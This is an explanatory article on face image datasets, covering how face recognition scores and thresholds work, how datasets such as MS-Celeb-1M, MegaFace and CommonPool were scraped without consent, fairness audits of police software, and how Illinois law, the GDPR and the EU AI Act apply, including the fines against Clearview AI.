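# Face Image Datasets: Consent, Privacy, Demographic Labels and Fairness Audits

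## How face datasets are used and why a photograph becomes biometric data

A face dataset is a collection of face photographs, usually sorted by person, that researchers and companies use to train or test software. Many of the largest were built by scraping, in which a program copies images in bulk from websites or search engines. Celebrities dominate these collections because the web has many pictures of each celebrity under a known name. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) list border control, phone unlocking and surveillance among the current uses of the resulting software.

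Critics, regulators and dataset creators have argued for years about whether anyone should have collected the pictures this way and whether the software works equally well for everyone. Both arguments depend on technical details, mainly how the software processes a photograph and how it determines whether two photographs show the same person.

### From a photograph to a score

A face recognition system turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. For example, a camera frame of somebody crossing a station hall holds about two million pixel values, most of them floor and wall. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks on it, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The system then rotates, scales and crops the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions. This step, called alignment, leaves a square of 112 by 112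 pixels, which a neural network converts into 512 numbers, the face embedding. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) traces these sizes down to the last stage, a single similarity score. *CipherFace* (2025) cites an estimate that detection contributes up to 42% of a system's overall performance and alignment another 6%.

The 512 numbers are useful because the network gives similar lists to photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists to photographs of different people. Nobody can read a nose or a jawline from them. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a surveillance system, puts the size of each list, or embedding, at about 2 KB, so a million would fit into 2 GB.

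The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. One treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

To compute the score, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each arrow. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that both arrows point the same way. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, the stored face were (1, 2, 2) and a new photograph gave (2, 1, 2). The products add up to 8, each arrow has length 3, and the score is 8/9, or 0.89. A photograph of somebody else that gave (2, 2, −1) would score 4/9, or 0.44. A system that accepts every score above a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first photograph and reject the second.

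### The threshold and the two error rates

Two photographs of one person practically never give identical embeddings, and strangers sometimes look alike, so any threshold will get some pairs wrong. In an invented test of twenty comparisons, ten same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.73, 0.69, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.38, and ten different-person pairs score 0.55, 0.44, 0.36, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 and −0.05. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects.

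| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. To lower both, one needs a better model or better photographs.

Real systems work at far lower false match rates than this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public test of face recognition algorithms with a default false match rate of one in a million. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, one algorithm ranked slightly above the middle of more than 350 entries did best on border photographs. Its false non-match rate for them at that setting was 0.0108, which means it would turn away about one genuine traveller in 93.

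A similarity threshold is meaningful only for the model and pictures it was chosen for. *City Sentinel* and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, both compare 512-number embeddings from the same family of networks by cosine similarity, but the first uses a threshold of 0.35 and the second uses 0.72. *Drishti* bases its threshold on 200 pairs of photographs, enough to catch gross errors but too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million.

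### Verification and identification

Systems use the score for verification or identification. In verification, the software compares a new photograph with one stored reference to check whether the person is who they claim to be, as passport gates do. In identification, the software tries to find out who an unknown person is. It compares the photograph with every entry in a gallery, a stored collection of known faces, and ranks the entries by similarity, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes. If the person is not in the gallery, every candidate the system returns is wrong.

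Identification multiplies the chances of error because each search compares a face with every entry in the gallery. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a live police system at a threshold of 0.6. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory expected one false match per 60,000 people with a watchlist of 1,000 images, and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Both figures equal one false match per 60 million comparisons. By the same arithmetic, a system set to NIST's default of one false match per million comparisons would return, on average, one wrong candidate each time it searched a gallery of a million strangers.

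An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Ten wrong alerts out of 2,077 is about 0.5%, so the lower rate presumably divides them by all the faces the cameras scanned. Neither rate includes people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

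Searches of stored photographs show most clearly the trade-off between finding the right person and returning false candidates. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers ran the software behind the UK's Police National Database against a gallery of about 180,000 images, making 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people in the gallery and returned no false candidates in searches for people who were absent. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised these rates to 99.0% and 2.7%, and lowering it to 0.70 raised them to 99.8% and 32.6%.

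### Training, testing and searching

A collection of face photographs can be used as training data, as test data, or as the gallery a recognition system searches for matches, and these uses affect the people pictured very differently.

Training needs the most pictures, including several of each person. ArcFace, a widely used training method, gives each person in the dataset a reference direction and adjusts the network until the embeddings of that person's photographs point close to it and away from everyone else's, with a margin in between. Linghu and colleagues trained their models this way on 1.3 million images of more than 28,000 people. Developers then discard the reference directions and keep the network, which can embed faces that were never in the dataset. The training pictures therefore help make other people findable, though being in the training data does not by itself make someone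 findable.

Testing needs fewer pictures than training, and they show people who were not in the training data. The choice of pairs determines how hard the test is. One ArcFace model that Linghu and colleagues trained reached 99.67% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an old and now easy benchmark. It averaged 95.43% on Racial Faces in the Wild, which pairs each person with the most similar-looking strangers from the same ethnic group. A system can therefore score nearly perfectly on a dataset that doesn't test its weaknesses.

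A gallery needs only one picture of a person to make them findable. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The same folder of named pictures could be put to any of these uses, and a person could reasonably accept one and refuse another.

### When a photograph turns into biometric data

Biometric data is data about the body, processed so that it can identify a person. An ordinary photograph of a face is not biometric data by itself. According to *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that is under review after a change in the law, a photograph yields biometric data once somebody applies a technical process to it, such as extracting facial features, and the result can single out an individual. In the pipeline above, that happens when the system computes the embedding, however briefly the embedding exists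 and whether or not anyone intends to identify the person with it. Other laws define biometric data differently.

On this reading, a photograph can become biometric data years later and far from where it was taken, and the person shown would have no way of noticing. Training a network on the photograph seems to count too, since the network computes an embedding of every face on every pass, even if nobody keeps the embeddings.

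Several people have a stake in a photograph that ends up in a face dataset. For example, a photographer might post wedding pictures on a photo-sharing website under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them. The photographer owns the copyright, the guest in a picture is its subject, and the website hosts it under its own terms. A dataset creator scrapes the picture and files it with others of the same guest. Later users, whom the creator may never hear of, download the dataset and run their own software on it. The licence covers only the photographer and whoever copies the picture, not the guest, who signed nothing. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, write that many dataset developers mistakenly assume that such licences take care of privacy.

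A leak of face data is more serious than a leak of most personal data. People can replace a leaked password, but the ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024) notes that they cannot easily change their facial features, so they can lose control of their data indefinitely. The guidance also describes how an embedding can link otherwise unconnected databases, and how an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a likeness of the face from the embedding.

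*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) disputes part of this. Different networks give different embeddings of the same face, so an operator who discovers a theft can switch to another network and enrol everyone again, after which the stolen embeddings no longer match. This seems a real remedy for a bank or an employer, though perhaps an incomplete one. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* examines how far one network's embeddings can be converted into another's, and wherever conversion works, a stolen embedding keeps some of its value. The remedy hardly helps people in scraped datasets. The argument for revocable embeddings assumes that face images are already public, and anybody who has the photograph can compute a new embedding with any network.

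### Sensitive attributes and fairness audits

A sensitive attribute is a trait for which people may be treated unequally, such as race, gender, age, disability or skin tone. In *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) graded face datasets on four such attributes (sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age) and on whether the people shown reported the attribute themselves or an annotator judged it from their appearance.

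A fairness audit compares a system's error rates between groups of people. The auditor sorts the test photographs by a sensitive attribute, runs the system on each group at the same threshold, and measures the false match and false non-match rates. Using the same threshold matters because a deployed system normally has only one. Linghu and colleagues complain that in most research papers, each group still gets its own best threshold, which makes systems look fairer than they are.

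The National Physical Laboratory's test of the police software was such an audit. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false candidate for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 there were no false candidates, but a gap opened in correct matches, with the software finding 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. The person harmed by a false candidate is the one in the gallery, whom the police may then treat as a possible suspect.

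An audit can also change what an operator does, at least for a while. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later.

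The laboratory could run this audit because it had photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, who had given informed consent and stated their own ethnicity. Scraped datasets usually lack both consent and self-reported ethnicity. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 datasets that researchers had used in fairness evaluations and found only four that mention consent. Because the creators of scraped datasets did not ask people about their attributes, these were either unrecorded or guessed. WebFace-260M, a far larger training collection than the one Linghu and colleagues used, has no reliable demographic labels. Racial Faces in the Wild has ethnic labels, but Linghu and colleagues had to correct them before their tests because the dataset listed a few people under more than one ethnicity.

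## How face photographs were collected without consent

In the 1990s, researchers who needed face photographs mostly had to take the pictures themselves. The biggest such effort was the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), for which the US Department of Defense and NIST paid $6.5 million. A team under Harry Wechsler at George Mason University photographed people in 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, producing 14,126 images of 1,199 people. According to NIST, the photographers used the same physical setup every time but had to reassemble it for each session, so the pictures varied slightly. Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues gave one portion of the images to researchers and held the rest back for testing (*The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms*, 1998).

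People who sat for such sessions generally knew why. In *About Face*, a survey of face datasets, Raji and Fried (2021) found that papers from this period often mention informed consent and a privacy policy. For instance, the organisers of a government test in 2000 described their subjects as unpaid volunteers who had agreed after a briefing on the purpose. Copies also spread slowly, because several creators sent out their datasets on physical hard drives. But consent was never universal. In 1964 the computer scientist Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, tried to match a photograph against a book of mugshots.

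Software that did well on staged photographs did worse when the light, pose or expression changed. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues pointed out in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that in many applications nobody controls these conditions, and in 2007 they released a dataset of news photographs. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had written a program that copied captioned photographs from Yahoo News between 2002 and 2004. The dataset's 13,233 images of 5,749 people came from that collection. According to the *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page, the only constraint on the faces was that an automatic detector had found them.

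Nobody asked the people in one dataset of face photographs for their consent. In *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, Harvey (2022) notes that in January 2022 anyone could still use the dataset for commercial or even military purposes, with no terms of use. Harvey runs Exposing.ai, a project that traces where image datasets come from and who uses them.

Demand for photographs then rose sharply. In 2014 Facebook trained a neural network called DeepFace on four million pictures of more than 4,000 of its users. DeepFace reached 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 27% less error than the previous best system. University researchers had no comparable collection, so they gathered pictures from the web.

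### What the 2021 survey counted

Raji and Fried gathered 133 face datasets that researchers, companies and governments created between 1976 and 2019. They limited themselves to still photographs and recorded each dataset's size, purpose and source of pictures. Together the datasets hold about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. Their breakdown by period covers 120 of the datasets:

| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset |
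|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 |
| 1996–2006 | 37 | 11,250 |
| 2007–2013 | 33 | 46,308 |
| 2014–2019 | 45 | 2,620,489 |

A few very large datasets make up a large share of these totals. One celebrity dataset from 2018 accounts for 50 million of the images, and a single NIST test collection accounts for 14.4 million of the people. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers usually built datasets than of how most of the people in them came to be included.

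The best-known figure from Raji and Fried's survey is 8.7%, which journalists have described in two ways. Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields’ ethical backslide* gives it as the share of recent datasets with subject consent, down from over 86% in 1996–2006. The Hustle's *Facial recognition has come a long way* (2021) gives it as the share of picture sources that were photo shoots. The Hustle's description fits the survey, which sorted datasets by where the pictures came from, such as photo shoots, web searches, surveillance cameras or mugshots, and did not count how many had consent. Raji and Fried do note that papers about photo shoots often mention consent explicitly.

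The figure is only a rough measure of consent, because some creators outside the photo studio paid or persuaded people to donate pictures, and those people agreed. The counts are also small, at about 32 of 37 datasets (86%) and about four of 45 (8.7%). Still, chance or classification is unlikely to explain a fall from 32 to four.

### How scrapers built MS-Celeb-1M

After 2014, the usual way to build a large face dataset was to start from a list of names and collect pictures with a search engine. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this procedure in unusual detail. The Microsoft team wanted software that could recognise a million celebrities and link each face to an entry in a knowledge base, to distinguish people with the same name, such as the actress Anne Hathaway and Shakespeare's wife.

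The names in MS-Celeb-1M came from Freebase, a large database of facts about people and things. The researchers kept the entries for real people, ranked them by how often each one appeared on the web, and selected the top million. Few of these people were celebrities in the usual sense. More than 90% of them appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, while the most famous appeared in over a million. The training photographs covered only the top 100,000 names, but even that group included some people who appeared in fewer than 30 documents. A local politician or a journalist could easily have ranked that high.

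For each of the 100,000 names, the team retrieved about 100 images from popular search engines. Some of these images show somebody else. Guo and colleagues give the example of a picture in the Steve Jobs folder that blends his face with that of Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film. The folder also has a photograph said to show Jobs in high school, so searching for adults' names can also bring in pictures of minors. Raji and Fried report that the makers of LFW+, an extension of Labeled Faces in the Wild, deliberately looked for minors by searching Google Images for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager", and that creators of datasets with children in them rarely obtained even the parents' consent.

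Guo and colleagues then downloaded the pictures and distributed them as thumbnails and cropped faces, so deleting a photograph from the web does not remove the copies. Some creators instead release a list of web addresses. Deleted pictures then drop out of later downloads, but every new user has to scrape the web again.

The team used face detection to crop each picture, and supplied the crops both with and without alignment. The crops leave out the surrounding web page, which can help a person check the name. Guo and colleagues relied on this context when they labelled photographs for their own test set, going back to the original page in doubtful cases.

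The researchers did not clean the training set by hand. For the test set, at least two of them judged each candidate picture, and they spent hundreds of hours on about 30,000 images. Checking 10 million images as carefully would have taken tens of thousands of hours. They also had little technical reason to try, because neural networks can learn well from data with some wrong labels. After training on the uncleaned pictures, their network could name the person in 72.8% of randomly chosen test photographs when it was set so that 95% of the names it gave were correct. A small share of wrong labels barely affects the accuracy that researchers measure, but that does not help a person whose face is stored under the wrong name.

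Many datasets also attach descriptions to the faces. *This is how we lost control of our faces* (2021), a news article on Raji and Fried's survey, reports that automatically generated labels with offensive terms began to appear as datasets grew to tens of millions of photographs. The survey's example of insulting labels is CelebA, a 2015 celebrity dataset that marks each image yes or no for forty attributes, including "chubby", "double chin", "big nose" and "attractive". Nobody could apply "attractive" consistently. Whether a program or a paid worker assigned such labels, the person pictured would not have been consulted, and the survey does not establish how many came from each.

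Guo and colleagues released about 10 million images, which they described as the largest public face training set in the world. They chose well-known people partly because they expected those pictures to be easier to redistribute. They also published the full list of a million names and encouraged other researchers to bring in outside data for the people whose pictures the team had not yet gathered.

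### Cameras, photo albums and mugshots

Other researchers photographed or filmed people going about their day. Harvey (2021) describes several cases in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”*. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, faculty used an 800 mm telephoto lens to photograph more than 1,700 students and staff from an office window as they walked to and from class. US defence and intelligence bodies funded the work. At Duke University, a researcher recorded about 2,000 students with eight cameras during the busy periods between lectures, to develop software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Researchers in Zurich posted signs before filming outside a university building, but Harvey does not regard this as consent. One student apparently objected, and the footage shows the student making a rude gesture at the camera and walking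 off.

A Stanford researcher built the Brainwash dataset, used to train head-detection software, from 11,917 images taken from a San Francisco café's livestream on three days in 2014. The Oxford Town Centre dataset shows about 2,200 pedestrians filmed by a public surveillance camera at a street corner. These collections are smaller than the scraped ones, but they were attractive because they resemble the scenes where surveillance software will be used. Several are not strictly face datasets, since they are used to detect or track whole bodies.

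Flickr, a photo-sharing website, had many pictures of ordinary people. Earlier collections of faces from the internet had tended to include too many celebrities, according to *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*. In June 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of 100 million photos and videos from the site. Its creators said they wanted to help researchers who lacked the data that Facebook and Google had. Researchers at the University of Washington used the list to build *MegaFace* (2015), a benchmark that tests whether software can find the right face among up to a million distractors, which are faces of other people taken from Flickr. Harvey counts about 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people in MegaFace, taken from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users.

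Some of the photographs came from governments. Raji and Fried list mugshots among the sources, often of dead people whom the police had booked several times, and NIST has used photographs from a State Department archive of Mexican visa applications. People under arrest cannot decline to be photographed, and visa applicants who decline presumably don't get a visa, so neither group could freely give informed consent, at least to the later use of their photographs in software tests.

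### What a Creative Commons licence does and does not settle

Dataset creators who used Flickr often relied on Creative Commons licences. The creators of Yahoo's list described it as "free and legal to use". Harvey considers this misleading even as a statement about copyright, because most of the licences carry conditions. By his February 2022 count, about 302 million of Flickr's 478 million openly licensed or public-domain items barred commercial use, and nearly all required credit to the author. Most MegaFace photographs were not licensed for commercial use, but researchers at many companies used them.

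Even a dataset creator who met every condition of a Creative Commons licence would have permission only from the photographer, who can let others copy a picture but cannot give up the privacy of the people in it. Creative Commons, which publishes the licences, said in 2019 that it designed them to ease copyright restrictions.

Somebody who let a friend post a holiday picture on Flickr in 2006 agreed, at most, to people looking at it. Informed consent depends on knowing the use, and hardly any Flickr user could have foreseen a benchmark for finding a face among a million strangers. Small children in family albums could not have agreed to anything. A dataset creator might reply that photographers normally ask their friends before posting pictures, and that a public album with an open licence invites strangers to use it. This is a fair defence of using a photograph to illustrate a blog post,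 but a much weaker defence of using it for face recognition.

Harvey adds that the licences put face recognition developers in an impossible position, because they must credit the author by name, and attaching a name to biometric data may break European or US biometric law. This argument seems too strong, because the name is the photographer's, and the photographer is usually not the person pictured. It does apply to self-portraits. For family albums, the account name can lead to the people shown, so full compliance with the licence could make them easier to identify.

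### Scraping in the 2020s

Web scraping has since grown far beyond face datasets. CommonPool, released in April 2023, lists the addresses of 12.8 billion captioned web images for training general image-text models. Its creators drew the addresses from an archive of web pages saved between 2014 and 2022. They warned that the list very probably contained sensitive data, and they ran a free face detector over the images so that the download script blurs every detected face by default.

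Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tested how well CommonPool's face detection worked. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool with the default settings and ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 of those images. Rekognition reported a face in 1,445 images where the original detector had marked none. The team inspected all of these by eye and found real people in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234. If the whole collection has the same proportion of images with real people the original detector missed, it contains about 109 million of them. Allowing for sampling error, the team estimates between 100 and 119 million.

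The true number of images with an unblurred face is probably higher, because the team did not count images in which the first detector blurred some faces but missed others, and because both detectors will have missed some faces. However, most of the missed faces are under 400 square pixels, or roughly 20 by 20. Recognition networks normally use much larger crops and could probably do little with many of these faces. The estimate also covers all 12.8 billion entries, although 21.4% of the links in the sample had failed by April 2025.

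Of the 854 images, 48 clearly showed a child under 13 and 52 came with a name. Scaled up, that is about six million unblurred pictures of young children, though 48 cases are a small number on which to base the estimate. Hong and colleagues also found credit cards, passports and a child's birth certificate, and they estimate that at least 136,000 images show the résumés of people they could trace online. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

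Users can also turn off the blurring with a setting, and the coordinates that the script uses to blur faces could just as easily be used to extract the faces. Website owners who objected also had limited success. The download tool skips individual images tagged "do not crawl" but, by default, ignores robots.txt, the file that contains a site's rules for all crawlers.

Creators of new face datasets continue to use search engines. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built *Face4FairShifts*, a benchmark of 100,000 images, to test whether fairness methods still work when the style of picture changes. They wrote a crawler that gathered images, mostly art and sketches, through Google and Bing from sites such as YouTube, Etsy and the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. For photographs of real people, they reused 30,000 images from CelebA, which itself draws partly on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and hired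 annotators to label them again. Reusing these images, which others had scraped years before, let them avoid scraping new photographs.

### Harms to the people shown

The clearest harm so far to the people in these collections is the loss of control over where their pictures go. Harvey traced the images by reviewing research papers by hand, counting only papers whose authors must have downloaded them. He found the San Francisco café customers in projects at China's National University of Defense Technology, and the Duke students in a paper by SenseNets and SenseTime, companies that have supplied technology for monitoring Uighur Muslims. Public records that a New York Times reporter obtained linked MegaFace to the Turkish police, the Danish national police, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the founder of Clearview AI, a company that scraped social media to build a searchable face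 database.

This evidence shows that the organisations used the pictures, but not that the pictures improved any system in service or led to anyone being arrested or watched. If they did improve one, the main victims would be the people it later tracked, most of whom are not in the dataset.

Scraped datasets have also exposed private material. LAION-5B, a scraped collection that overlaps heavily with CommonPool, was used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Hong and colleagues report that one person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of the LAION team answered that the website hosting the images was responsible. In December 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse material through the collection's links. The creators took the collection down, then released a version without the links they had identified. Each further copy of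 those images harms the children in them, regardless of how anyone uses the trained models.

In experiments, researchers have recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators by entering captions from the training data, and some were nearly identical to the originals. Deleting a photograph from a dataset may therefore come too late if a model has already been trained on it. The experiments do not show whether anyone has used this method against a particular person.

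Research on these datasets has not shown that anyone has used them to commit fraud with a scraped credit card or passport, stalk someone through the home address on a résumé, or identify a stranger from a leaked set of faces. These fears are reasonable, but much of the same material was already on the open web, where a criminal could find it without the dataset. Hong and colleagues answer that information is hard to find in practice when it is scattered, and that gathering it in one place removes this protection. Their argument is more convincing for a sorted face dataset with names than for 12.8 billion unsorted links.

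In the 2021 article, Raji treats the violation of privacy as a harm in itself, before any misuse. On that view, people are harmed even if they never learn of their inclusion, as most will not. A critic could say that a person who never notices and suffers no consequence has lost very little, but people who do not know they are included cannot object, and dataset creators often rely on them to do so. CommonPool, for example, has a tool that lets people search for their own data and ask for its removal, but they first have to suspect that it is there.

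At a 2017 exhibition in London, visitors could search MegaFace for their own faces. Harvey reports in *MegaPixels* that about 15,000 people used the installation and that two said they had found themselves in a dataset they had never heard of.

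## What the law says about collecting faces without consent

A person who finds their own face in a dataset, as two visitors to the London exhibition said they had, may have a legal claim against whoever collected it. Three laws matter most. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets individuals sue private companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies mainly on national regulators, and the UK kept a nearly identical version when it left the EU. The EU's AI Act bans one way of building face recognition databases. All three laws are strict as written, but people whose pictures strangers scraped have received almost nothing. The Illinois act has cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars, but for scanning the faces of their own users.

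| | Illinois act | GDPR | AI Act scraping ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, scans of hand or face geometry, and identifying information based on them | Data from technical processing of the body that allows identification, with the strictest rules where identification is the purpose | Face images that an AI system scrapes indiscriminately for a recognition database |
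| Permission needed | Written notice and a written release | A legal ground under Article 6 and, for special category data, an exception under Article 9 | No permission lifts the ban |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone whose rights a company infringes | National regulators, and individuals who sue for damage | National authorities |
| Cost of a breach | $1,000 per person for negligence, $5,000 for reckless or intentional breaches | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |

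### The Illinois act

The Illinois act also requires a company to publish a schedule for destroying the data, and the company may not profit from the data or pass it on without consent. Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs* lists these rules, along with the notice and the release, in its summary of a suit over Lensa, an app that turned selfies into stylised portraits. Lensa users argued that Prisma, the app's maker, had broken the rules by training its model on the geometry of their faces. A federal judge sent them to private arbitration in 2023 because the app's terms of use required it.

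The act excludes photographs, and defendants have often argued that it must also exclude anything a computer derives from them. Courts have mostly rejected this argument because the act covers scans of face geometry, however they are made. A 2024 decision, *Zellmer v. Meta*, is more useful to dataset creators. A man who had never used Facebook sued because the company had computed numbers from his face in photographs his friends uploaded. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against him, finding that those numbers could not identify him. Most faces in a dataset like MegaFace have no name attached, so its users could try the same defence. Plaintiffs could reply that an embedding can identify a stranger once somebody has a named photograph to compare it with.

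The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue over a breach of the act without proving harm, which makes class actions expensive for defendants. *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (Duane Morris, 2025) describes a suit over an Amazon tool that let shoppers try on products virtually. The class has more than 100,000 members, so Amazon could owe over $100 million even at the lower rate of damages.

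Potential damages used to be much larger. In 2023, in a case about White Castle staff who scanned their fingers at work, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate breach. The burger chain estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Legislators responded in August 2024 with an amendment that limits each person to one recovery. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled that the limit also applies to suits that were pending when the amendment passed.

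The amendment matters for face datasets because they hold several pictures of each person, about seven in MegaFace. Under the 2023 ruling, a company that negligently processed all seven without permission might have owed one Illinois resident $7,000, and perhaps far more if every training pass counted as a scan. Under the amendment, it would owe $1,000.

### The GDPR and the grounds other than consent

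Under the GDPR, a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so anyone who copies it for a dataset needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Consent is one, but companies more often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interest against the rights of the people shown.

An Article 6 ground is not enough for some biometric data. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and this category includes biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. A company that searches a database for a suspect clearly has this purpose. A researcher who trains a network could argue, with some justification, that the aim is to improve software and not to identify the people in the training pictures. However, training on a face dataset consists largely of teaching the network to tell those people apart, and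 a regulator might well regard that as identification.

If Article 9 applies, dataset creators have few exceptions to choose from. The clearest is explicit consent, which scrapers don't have. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the person must have published the data themselves, and the EU's highest court said in 2023 that this takes a clear and deliberate act. A wedding guest whose picture a photographer posted has not done this. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, goes further in its guidelines on police use of face recognition. It takes the view that a person who publishes a photograph of themselves has not also published the biometric data that software can extract from it.

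The research exception is the most promising for universities. Article 9 allows processing that is necessary for scientific research, provided that EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards such as replacing names with codes. German law lets researchers process special category data without consent if the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. The GDPR also excuses researchers from telling people that they hold their data when doing so would take disproportionate effort, which the creator of a dataset of half a million unnamed faces could easily claim.

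So a European university might lawfully build a scraped face dataset and use it for its own experiments. Publishing the dataset is harder to justify. A company that downloads it needs its own legal ground. The safeguards also offer little protection once anyone can get a copy for any purpose, as happened with Labeled Faces in the Wild.

People can complain to a regulator for free or go to court for compensation, but unlike in Illinois, they have to show that they suffered some damage to be compensated. This is hard for someone who never knew they were in a dataset.

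### The AI Act's scraping ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or from surveillance cameras. This probably does not outlaw most of the datasets described so far, although the wording may seem to.

In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission reads the ban much more narrowly. It compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can. A search for pictures of specific people, or of a group defined in advance, falls outside the ban. So do databases that nobody uses to recognise people. The Commission's example is a set of face images used to train or test models, where the people in the images are not identified.

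MS-Celeb-1M would probably have escaped on the first point, because Microsoft's team started from a list of names, though the list had 100,000 people on it. MegaFace had no such list, but its faces were unnamed distractors in a test. The act also exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research. The ban therefore targets face search engines and poses little legal risk to the creator of a training dataset. A dataset could still fall under the ban later if a company loaded its images into a searchable gallery and kept adding to them by indiscriminate scraping, because the Commission's exception for training data would no longer apply.

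Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports the same €35 million ceiling for the act's newer ban on apps that produce fake nude pictures. The act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, so a face search company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €1.4 million, far less than under the GDPR.

### Clearview AI in Europe

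Regulators have pursued Clearview AI harder than any other company. It sells searches of its scraped face database to police and security agencies. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) puts the database at more than 60 billion images.

Privacy groups in several European countries challenged Clearview in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview does not appear to have paid any of them.

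Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. European regulators have no Clearview assets to seize, and US courts generally do not enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says it is going badly.

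Regulators struggle to collect fines even from companies with large European offices. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Those companies will probably have to pay if they lose their appeals, but Clearview may never have to.

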